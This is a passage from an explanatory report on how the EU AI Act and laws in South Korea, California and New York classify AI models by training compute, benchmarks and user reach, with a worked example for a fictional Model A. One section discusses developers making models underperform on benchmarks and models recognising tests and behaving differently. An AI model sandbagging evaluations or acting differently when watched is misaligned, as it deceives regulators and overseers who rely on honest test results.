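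An earlier draft had a lower figure of 10²² FLOP, according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after noticing that its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think typical of the models the Act should cover. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the higher figure and another 126 that might, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

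The Commission accepts that the criterion can misclassify models in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion, since it produces text, but it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. The same applies to a model that only composes songs. In exceptional cases, a model below 10²³ FLOP can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. A developer can therefore use the compute threshold as a first check, but the statutory definition determines whether a model is general-purpose.

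### The EU's class for models with systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model enters the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

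Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts this route under the heading "Compute threshold condition", although the legal condition is about capabilities.

For a developer, the procedure under Article 52 runs as follows:

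1. Before the main training run begins, it estimates the total compute. The Commission expects this because companies have to reserve computing capacity in advance.
2. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, it notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. It gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at it.
3. If the estimate is lower, it keeps monitoring its use of compute and notifies the Commission if the total reaches the threshold, or if it learns that it will.
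4. With the notification, it may present arguments that the model does not belong in the class.
5. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. Before a rejection, the developer can see a draft of the decision and respond.

The developer must supply the evidence in step 4. It can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, using actual or forecast benchmark results together with facts about the model's architecture, size, data and expected use of tools. The Commission will then consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and whether other evidence indicates that the model is among the most advanced at that time. The developer's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

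The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the model's capabilities (including its autonomy and access to tools), its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months,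 but only for objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation.

The Commission can also designate a model when its developer fails to report that the model has met the condition. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the developer.

### Estimating Model A's training compute

Developers can estimate compute from their hardware or from a model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. For a standard language model, the architecture method comes down to a short formula:

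**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, process the token. The other four calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Model A has 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹), and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

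The hardware method can serve as a check. Suppose the developer trained Model A on 10,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips averaged 40% of that speed. Together they would have performed 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so training would have taken about 52 days.

Model A's training compute is 180 times the criterion for general-purpose models and 1.8 times the threshold for the stricter class. It crossed that threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little more than halfway through training. The developer had to notify the Commission before then, because it had already planned to train on the full 15 trillion.

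The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models consist of separate parts, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time, so using their total number of parameters can lead to an overestimate of compute. If Model A activated 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold.

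The formula also covers only the main training run. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, training compute includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. For example, using a trillion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens of training data for Model A would add about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 11%. The factor here is 2 because generating text does not adjust the model's parameters.

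Later training by the same developer also counts towards the model's total training compute. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so a new version number does not reset the count. Fine-tuning by another company raises the separate question of who is responsible for the result.

These additions don't change Model A's class in the EU because the model was already above the threshold. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would have to use another 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the compute used for the main run.

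### Higher thresholds in South Korea, California and New York

South Korea set its compute threshold at ten times the EU's. The Ministry of Science and ICT published drafts of the detailed rules in September 2025. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025) describes the drafts as combining a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with additional risk-based criteria for frontier (most advanced) systems. One ambiguous passage in the law firm's summary suggests that a system could qualify through either compute or a separate designation, but according to the US government's guide for exporters, written after the law took effect, a system must meet all the conditions.

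On that reading, compute matters less to classification in South Korea than in the EU. A Korean system above the threshold must also meet the other criteria to fall in the class, whereas an EU model above the threshold falls in it unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

California and New York set thresholds for both training compute and developer revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Such a model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training through rewards) by the developer. A frontier model's developer has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. New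 York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds.

A revenue test spares start-ups some expensive paperwork, but it can give two companies with equally capable models different duties, because revenue reflects how much regulation a company can afford rather than how dangerous its model is. The EU's classification applies regardless of company size.

| Rule | Compute | Further test | Model A (1.8 × 10²⁵) |
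|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text; must really be general | Inside |
| EU, model with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Developer may contest it | Inside, unless it succeeds |
| South Korea, large-scale advanced AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | Risk-based criteria | Outside |
| California and New York, frontier model | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Outside |
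| Canada's bill, general-purpose system | None | Designed for many fields and purposes | The chat assistant would have been inside |

Model A's developer would therefore have to assess systemic risks for the EU, while the same model would be too small for the compute-based rules in the other places. The outcomes differ because legislators set different thresholds, not because of any difference in the facts or in how the laws count operations.

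### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The EU's legislators chose compute as a measure of capability although they knew it was imperfect. Recital 111 describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It also notes that a model's full range of capabilities may become clear only after its release. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so the duties can start while there is still time to test the model and add safeguards.

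Compute is also a practical measure because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in a single figure, which most developers can calculate without running any tests. The compute threshold also kept the class of models with systemic risk small at first. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and reported that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

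The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that compute does not reliably predict risk, and asks South Korea to remove the compute criterion from its law. It wants the country's AI Safety Research Institute to test models after deployment instead and publish the results. Such testing would produce better evidence about actual failures, but it would come too late for a danger that arises on the day of release, especially if the developer has published the weights and cannot recall them. Although compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, a threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine early.

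Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the threshold may select the wrong models. A smaller model deeply embedded in critical infrastructure can fall below it, while a model trained with enormous compute falls into the class even if it has few users. The Commission could correct the first error by designating the smaller model, provided that the model is general-purpose. They also point out that advances in reinforcement learning and efficiency have weakened the link between compute and capability.

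In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

The Commission doesn't need a new law to change the threshold. According to its own questions and answers, it can change the figure or introduce additional thresholds through a delegated act. Under Recital 111, the threshold "should be adjusted over time", but the Commission appears not to have changed it by early December 2026. The AI Office has published answers to frequent questions, though such guidance can only explain the threshold. The answers cover the relation between compute and systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations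 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

It is not obvious whether the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold should go up or down. The Act reserves the class for models that match the most advanced ones. If tens of models exceed the threshold and the best are far ahead of the rest, it no longer identifies the leaders, and the Commission should raise it. But better training methods let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may be able to do more harm than one from 2023. That is a reason to keep the threshold or even lower it.

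Whether to raise the threshold depends on whether the class is meant for the leading models or for dangerous ones. The text of the Act suggests it is meant for the leading models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models. The Commission agrees that the required level will rise as the leading models improve. This supports raising the threshold, but doing so would also exempt models whose capabilities were no safer than before. Leaving the threshold unchanged is more predictable for developers, and a company with an older or weaker model can still contest the presumption.

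Model A's developer is in a good position to contest the stricter classification, because the model's training compute is less than twice the threshold and many other models also exceed the threshold by late 2026. If benchmarks show that Model A is well behind the leading models, the developer can argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities. In the meantime, the developer must carry out every duty of the stricter class.

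### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

The Act's wording can be read to include every model with high-impact capabilities in the class, or only those that also present a systemic risk.

Article 51(1) suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be classified as presenting systemic risks, since it mentions no further condition. Recital 111 supports this reading. It says that systemic risks result from high-impact capabilities, so a model that has them should be considered to present such risks.

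However, under Article 3(65), systemic risk requires more than capability. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to the products built on the model. Article 52(2) also lets a developer argue that its model, "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks and so should not be in the class. This suggests that capabilities alone do not decide the classification. If they did, a developer could argue only that its model lacked them, and the legislators could have said so more simply.

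The European Commission takes a position between the two. It classifies a model as soon as the model has high-impact capabilities, without having to prove any particular risk. But it accepts that such a model might, exceptionally, present no systemic risk, and it allows the developer to make that case. In practice, the developer therefore bears the burden of proof. This seems the best reading because it gives effect to both articles.

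That burden will be very hard to meet. The Commission does not accept safeguards, existing or planned, as a reason for leaving the class. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. A developer could point to its small number of customers, but that is not a characteristic of the model and could change within a week. It is difficult to think of a characteristic that would make a model harmless while leaving it as capable as the leading models.

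Hacker and colleagues think that tying the class to capabilities makes it too narrow. They see no reason to call large-scale discrimination and false output systemic only when an advanced model causes them, since models of ordinary ability can cause them too. They draw on financial regulation, where systemic risk usually means that one failure sets off others through the connections between institutions. For example, if hundreds of employers and lenders rely on the same mediocre model, its bias affects all their decisions at once.

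Their criticism is convincing as an account of risk, but acting on it would require a different law. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider a model's reach, but the definition of systemic risk refers to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. A widely used model could therefore leave the class when more capable models overtake it, even if it has as many users as before.

### ESM3 and the limits of breadth

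ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that ESM3 should be in the EU's stricter class because it could help someone develop a biological weapon. They conclude that it is not in that class under the current rules.

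To assess the danger, they divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They base these judgements on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much such tools add to real-world risk. They are most concerned about the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it and run it without the safety filters that protect the larger ones.

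The legal obstacle is breadth, because only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk, however dangerous a specialised model may be. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks, such as predicting structures, labelling functions and generating new sequences, and other software can use its results. But all of these tasks concern proteins, and the Act leaves open whether variety within a single field is enough to make a model general-purpose. The Commission's criterion requires a model to generate language, or to generate images or video from text, and its examples exclude models that only simulate weather or other physical systems.

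Parts of the Act do support Qureshi and colleagues. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output. The legislators evidently had biology in mind, but they may have been thinking only of general models that can also handle biological data.

The compute figures in the paper need a correction. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version and say its developer trained it on 771 billion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their figure is much closer to the formula's result for the largest version, which is about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP with 98 billion parameters.

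One of their proposals is that the Commission drop the language requirement from its guidelines. The largest version of ESM3 would then meet the criterion for general-purpose models, but the training compute of the downloadable version would still be about fifteen times too low. To classify that version as general-purpose, the Commission would have to treat it as an exception, a model that is general despite its low compute.

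They also propose that the Commission interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51. They consider this the easiest short-term remedy, and the Commission could do it without waiting for Parliament. But it would have to defend the difficult claims that a model confined to proteins is general-purpose and that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

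They also propose amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer, but it fits the problem better. The case for regulating ESM3 rests on what it might help someone do with proteins, and would be just as strong if the model could do nothing else.

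## Measuring broad capabilities and reach

A regulator could test what a model can do and count how many people use it, instead of relying on compute. The AI Act's definitions leave room for this because they refer to competence, generality and capability, but the Act doesn't name any tests. On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts to help fill this gap. Four propose ways to measure generality, high-impact capabilities, dangerous behaviour and reach. The other two cover compute thresholds and modified models. All six are proposals, not Commission policy, so their thresholds don't bind developers.

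### Generality in four domains

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, which draws on psychologists' theories of human intelligence. They keep the four that they consider most relevant:

- *attention and search*, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- *comprehension and compositional expression*, or understanding ideas and expressing new ones
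- *conceptualisation, learning and abstraction*, or generalising from examples and instructions
- *quantitative and logical reasoning*

Evaluators first exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This would probably exclude the protein model ESM3. They then score the remaining models with a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe):

1. A language model rates how much of each ability every test question demands, following written rubrics. The existing set has more than 16,000 questions from established benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).
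2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each ability, the evaluators group the questions by level of demand. At each level they discard questions that demand more of another ability, so that weak logic does not lower the score for attention.
4. The model's score for an ability is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly.

For example, a model that answers 80% of reasoning questions correctly at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5 gets a reasoning score of 4. This score is more informative than an average across benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many points a model can get by guessing.

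Burden and colleagues also want to calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Recruiting 100,000 people to check a single question is impractical, so they would estimate the upper levels from easier questions and expert judgement, which would make the scale least certain for the most capable models. The calibration would also depend on whether the people tested were graduates or a cross-section of the public.

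The regulator then has to turn the scores into a decision. It could average them and set a threshold, or require a pass in, say, three of the four domains. The kind of average matters for an uneven model. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores. Most of the language models in the study had scores balanced enough that the choice of average made little difference.

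The threshold matters much more. Burden and colleagues leave it to the authorities but suggest 4.0 fits what regulators would expect of a competent model. OpenAI's o1 passes with an average of 5.33, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fails with 2.30. Their text treats GPT-4o as passing, although their table gives it 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B, which has twice as many parameters as the fictional Model A, also fails, with 3.73. Llama's failure is hard to reconcile with the Act's recital that a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are enough to qualify. A much lower threshold would fit the law better.

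Tools can also change a model's result. A web search makes up for missing knowledge, and a calculator hides weak arithmetic. Burden and colleagues propose setting the permitted tools in advance and giving every model the same ones. This makes the comparison fair, but the regulator still has to choose the tools, and that choice could move a model across the threshold.

### A single score for high-impact capabilities

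For the stricter class, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score. It looks for benchmarks that researchers generally accept, that together cover diverse abilities, and that the best models have not yet mastered. The tests should also be public and require at most roughly $1,000 or three days of one person's work.

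The study's basket has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge, GPQA-diamond tests difficult science, MATH-level-5 tests competition mathematics, and HumanEval tests short programming tasks. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine learning work as an agent. The study's worked example uses only the first four, with results from 33 models.

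The weights come from *principal components analysis*. The researchers first rescale the results so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate. Each model is then a point whose position depends on its four results. The points form a long, narrow cloud because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. The analysis finds the line along which the cloud is longest. The direction of this line gives the weight of each benchmark, and a model's position along it is its overall score. In the researchers' data, this line accounted for 69% of the variation between models.

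Let P, G, M and H stand for a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula is then:

**score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25**

The subtraction puts the average model in the sample at zero. To set the threshold, the regulator chooses a reference model it considers on the border of the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o for illustration. The results for Model A in this table are invented.

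| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Model A's result | Model A's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 0.60 | 1.96 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| **Score after subtracting 5.25** | | **0.98** | | **2.18** |

The study gives GPT-4o 0.99 because it uses unrounded weights. Model A is well above that threshold, so it has high-impact capabilities on this test. If the regulator chose o1-preview as the reference, the threshold would be 2.79 and Model A would fall below it. By July 2025, the researchers thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The formula ranks models, and the number that fall in the high-impact class depends on which reference the regulator chooses.

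After rescaling, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the weighted total, so a plain average would give nearly the same ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, which would suit a regulator better because a developer could understand and check it without any statistics.

Testing models in stages would save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded at the first stage. The next stage would require at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only the remaining models would take the expensive agent tests. These percentages are illustrative.

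A single score makes sense only if models differ mainly in general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this with a similar analysis of models released since 2019. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, so the drop is provisional, and the share stayed above 90% when he pooled models from all periods. But pooling inflates the share because newer models tend to be better at everything. A single score will probably miss more of the differences between models when a regulator compares models of the same age.

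Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months, but even that may be too slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that, from April 2024, the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own scores on the same index, estimates a rise of about 8 points between February and April 2026, a gain that had previously taken about six months. More frequent updates would keep up with the leading models but give developers less time to plan for a change of class.

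### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each of 60 benchmarks with the uncertainty in the scores, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as were those curated by experts, although differences in the benchmarks' ages make the second comparison uncertain.

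Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, this rule may apply too late or never, because mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep every model below full marks. Krakauer's fitted curves level off at about 94% for MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 92% for GPQA-diamond. The regulator would probably have to set a lower ceiling, which the proposal allows.

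Cutting evaluation costs can make the problem worse. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), the five best models on SWE-bench were within 1.3 percentage points of each other in spring 2026. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using only 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each problem would then be worth two percentage points, more than the gap between first and fifth place.

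Saturation does little harm if the threshold is low. When all the leading models score 95%, a model that scores 40% is clearly not one of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise describes saturated benchmarks as useful for coarse filtering but less reliable for ranking. But the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and as those improve, the threshold has to rise into the range where the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models.

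Replacing a benchmark is difficult too. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that people writing harder questions have to work at or near the limit of human expertise. Old and new models may also have few tests in common. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). A regulator would have to run the missing tests itself or make developers do so.

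Test questions can also get into the training data, so that a high score partly reflects memory. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that results on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect training on the software projects its problems come from. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that developers can test their own models, but because publication makes leaks more likely, they also suggest hidden test sets as a check. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though their sample included only four private ones. A hidden test can still expose a model that has memorised the public version.

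### Underperformance and test conditions

Leaked benchmark questions make a model look more capable than it is, which pushes it towards the stricter class. A developer that wants to avoid that class has an incentive to make its model look less capable. It could train the model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or test it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect developers not to understate their models' benchmark scores, because customers would see the low results. That deterrent is weak if the regulator uses older benchmarks that developers no longer advertise. The paper's other safeguards are more convincing. It would ban training on the test questions, and it would count the regulator's result if the regulator repeated a test using the developer's stated method and got a substantially better score.

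A model might also recognise a test and behave differently without any instruction from its developer. This kind of situational awareness is now a standard topic in safety assessments of leading models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a 2026 commentary on Anthropic's assessment of that model, lists it with sabotage and deception among the most important safety issues. A low score is harder to trust if the model recognised the test, although recognition does not prove that it was holding back. A high score is more reliable, provided the questions have not leaked, because a model cannot pretend to solve a problem it is unable to solve.

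Scores also depend on how much computation a model may use while answering. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of the 33 models in the example by Hobbhahn and colleagues because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it at the first stage. A higher token limit alone might have changed its class. The same table shows Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, slightly ahead of o1-preview in mathematics, which is implausible. The researchers describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures, and a real classification would need much more careful testing.

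In agent tests, every model would get the same basic tools, such as a command line and a file editor. This is enough to compare models, but a customer with better tools may bring out abilities that did not appear in the tests.

One way to avoid benchmark questions is to measure a model's perplexity, or how well it predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure for pacing AI development, not for classifying models under the Act. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models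 with the same perplexity, capabilities still rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models. A regulator that used only perplexity would miss much of this progress.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

Two equally capable models can differ in what they will help a user do. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) therefore proposes two triggers for the stricter class. The capability trigger uses general benchmarks like those above, and the safety trigger uses tests for specific harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

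The study is ambiguous about whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. Its recommendations base classification on both, but the safety tests are also meant to catch weaker models that a capability score would miss. If both triggers were required, a very capable model with good safeguards would escape the class, which contradicts the Commission's view that safeguards are no reason for leaving it. Requiring only one would fit the study's purpose better.

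Vanschoren proposes testing models in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take cheap capability tests, together with short tests for manipulation and loss of human control. Models that scored below the capability threshold and raised no warning signs would generally be exempt. The others would go on to detailed safety tests, as would any model intended for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis.

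This saves money, but a model with modest general ability and unusual skill in weapons biology could pass the first tier without being tested on biology. Such a model is the main reason for having a safety trigger, so the first tier should include at least a short test for each serious danger.

Vanschoren considers tests for cybersecurity fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI model tries to persuade another to transfer money. For loss of control, the research group METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. This test has begun to run out of long tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours. That lower bound would be enough to show that a model exceeds an eight-hour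 threshold, but not to compare it with a stronger model.

Leaked questions affect safety tests differently because a developer can train its model to refuse the known dangerous requests. The model then looks safer than it is and may avoid the classification. AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, mixes public and private prompts to make this harder.

### Counting users

A model doesn't have to be among the most capable to affect many people. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on bias. A chat assistant that leans slightly towards one political side, or keeps giving women and men stereotyped roles in stories, has a small effect on any one user. With millions of users, the same tendency could influence public debate or reinforce prejudice. The researchers do not think reach alone could plausibly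 cause a catastrophe, but they consider it almost certain that widely used models are already causing harm.

They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Companies that offer access to it, whether or not they developed it, would report three figures each month:

- registered users of a chat window or app who send more than a minimum number of requests
- unregistered users above the same minimum, counted by internet address
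- customers who send more than the minimum through a programming interface

The minimum number of uses should be above one, to leave out people who try a model once. One customer of a programming interface may run an app with a million users, but that customer would report those users itself. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model. Some people would be counted twice, such as those who use a model in both its developer's chat assistant and another company's app, but the researchers expect this to make little difference.

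One proposal is that reach should matter only when a model has millions of users. The EU AI Act instead presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That figure is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to how many people use the model or how often.

The main obstacle is the lack of public data on usage. Röttger and colleagues found too little to recommend exact thresholds, so they propose starting the reporting several months before any are set. Counts of downloads or online searches measure popularity, not use, and a survey would not help much because people often don't know which model they are using. Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the Act allows the authorities to demand monthly figures. After Model A's developer releases the weights, it cannot count the people who run their own copies.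 Other companies that host the model could report how many users they have, but the proposal leaves out private use at home.

The definition also misses some of the people bias harms most. If an employer uses a program built on Model A to screen 5,000 job applications, the recruiter counts as a user but the applicants do not. Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure because otherwise the major models would reach almost everyone online. That is a good reason to leave out people who merely read AI-generated text, but it is less convincing for people a system makes decisions about, since the company running the system could count them.

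Even with an accurate count, the stricter class might not help. Röttger and colleagues examined a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for these models and found that it focused mainly on dangerous capabilities. Some of its measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, would not make a chat assistant less biased. Other measures, such as the required reports on a model's risks, could cover bias if the developer chose to test for it.

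## Preparing the documentation

Each classification requires its own documents. Under EU law, Model A's developer must prepare one set because the model is general-purpose and a second because its training compute puts it in the systemic-risk class. If the chat assistant is high-risk, the developer must prepare a third set for it. The table compares these duties with those in South Korea's law and Canada's lapsed bill.

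| Class | Document | Who receives it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 10 years under the Code of Practice |
| | Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | 10 years under the Code of Practice |
| | Copyright policy | No recipient named | No fixed period |
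| | Summary of training content | The public | No fixed period |
| EU, model with systemic risk (in addition) | Safety framework and model report | AI Office; the public may get summaries | No period in Article 55 |
| EU, high-risk system | Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Authorities, on request | 10 years |
| | Instructions for use | Deployers, and usually the public | 10 years, with the technical documentation |
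| | Logs | Authorities, on request | At least 6 months |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Records of safety measures | Kept on file | 5 years |
| | Main points of the risk and explanation plans | The public | No period found in the main rules |
| South Korea, large-scale AI | Results of risk assessment and reduction | Minister of Science and ICT | No period found in the main rules |
| Canada's bill, general-purpose system | Plain-language description | Users or the public | No fixed period |
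| | Development records, third-party assessment, accountability framework | The AI and Data Commissioner, by order or in an audit | No fixed period |
| Canada's bill, high-impact system | Model card | Companies that receive the model | No fixed period |
| | Operating manual | Operators | No fixed period |
| | Operator's plain-language description | The public | No fixed period |
| | Development records, accountability framework | The Commissioner, by order or in an audit | No fixed period |

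### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, requires four documents for a general-purpose model, although some openly released models need only the last two:

1. technical documentation for the authorities
2. information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems
3. a policy for complying with EU copyright law
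4. a public summary of the content used for training

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The developer must provide a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must explain how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices. It must also describe where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Finally, it must report the training compute and the energy consumption, which it may estimate from the compute.

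Annex XII, the list for companies that build on the model, is shorter. It repeats most of the general description and adds practical facts, such as the maximum length of an input. It covers the type, origin and preparation of the training data, but leaves out compute, energy, design choices and the search for biases.

Supplying everything in Annex XII may not be enough. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the information must also enable companies that build the model into their own AI systems to understand its "capabilities and limitations" well and to comply with the Act themselves. The European Commission gives the same reasons for the duty in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

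The copyright policy has to cover how the developer identifies and respects rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Article 53 requires the developer to publish only one of the four documents, the training summary, and the AI Office provides a template for it.

Article 53 sets no retention period for technical documentation. A developer based outside the EU usually needs a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model's release. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep old versions for the same ten years.

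### The Code of Practice's form

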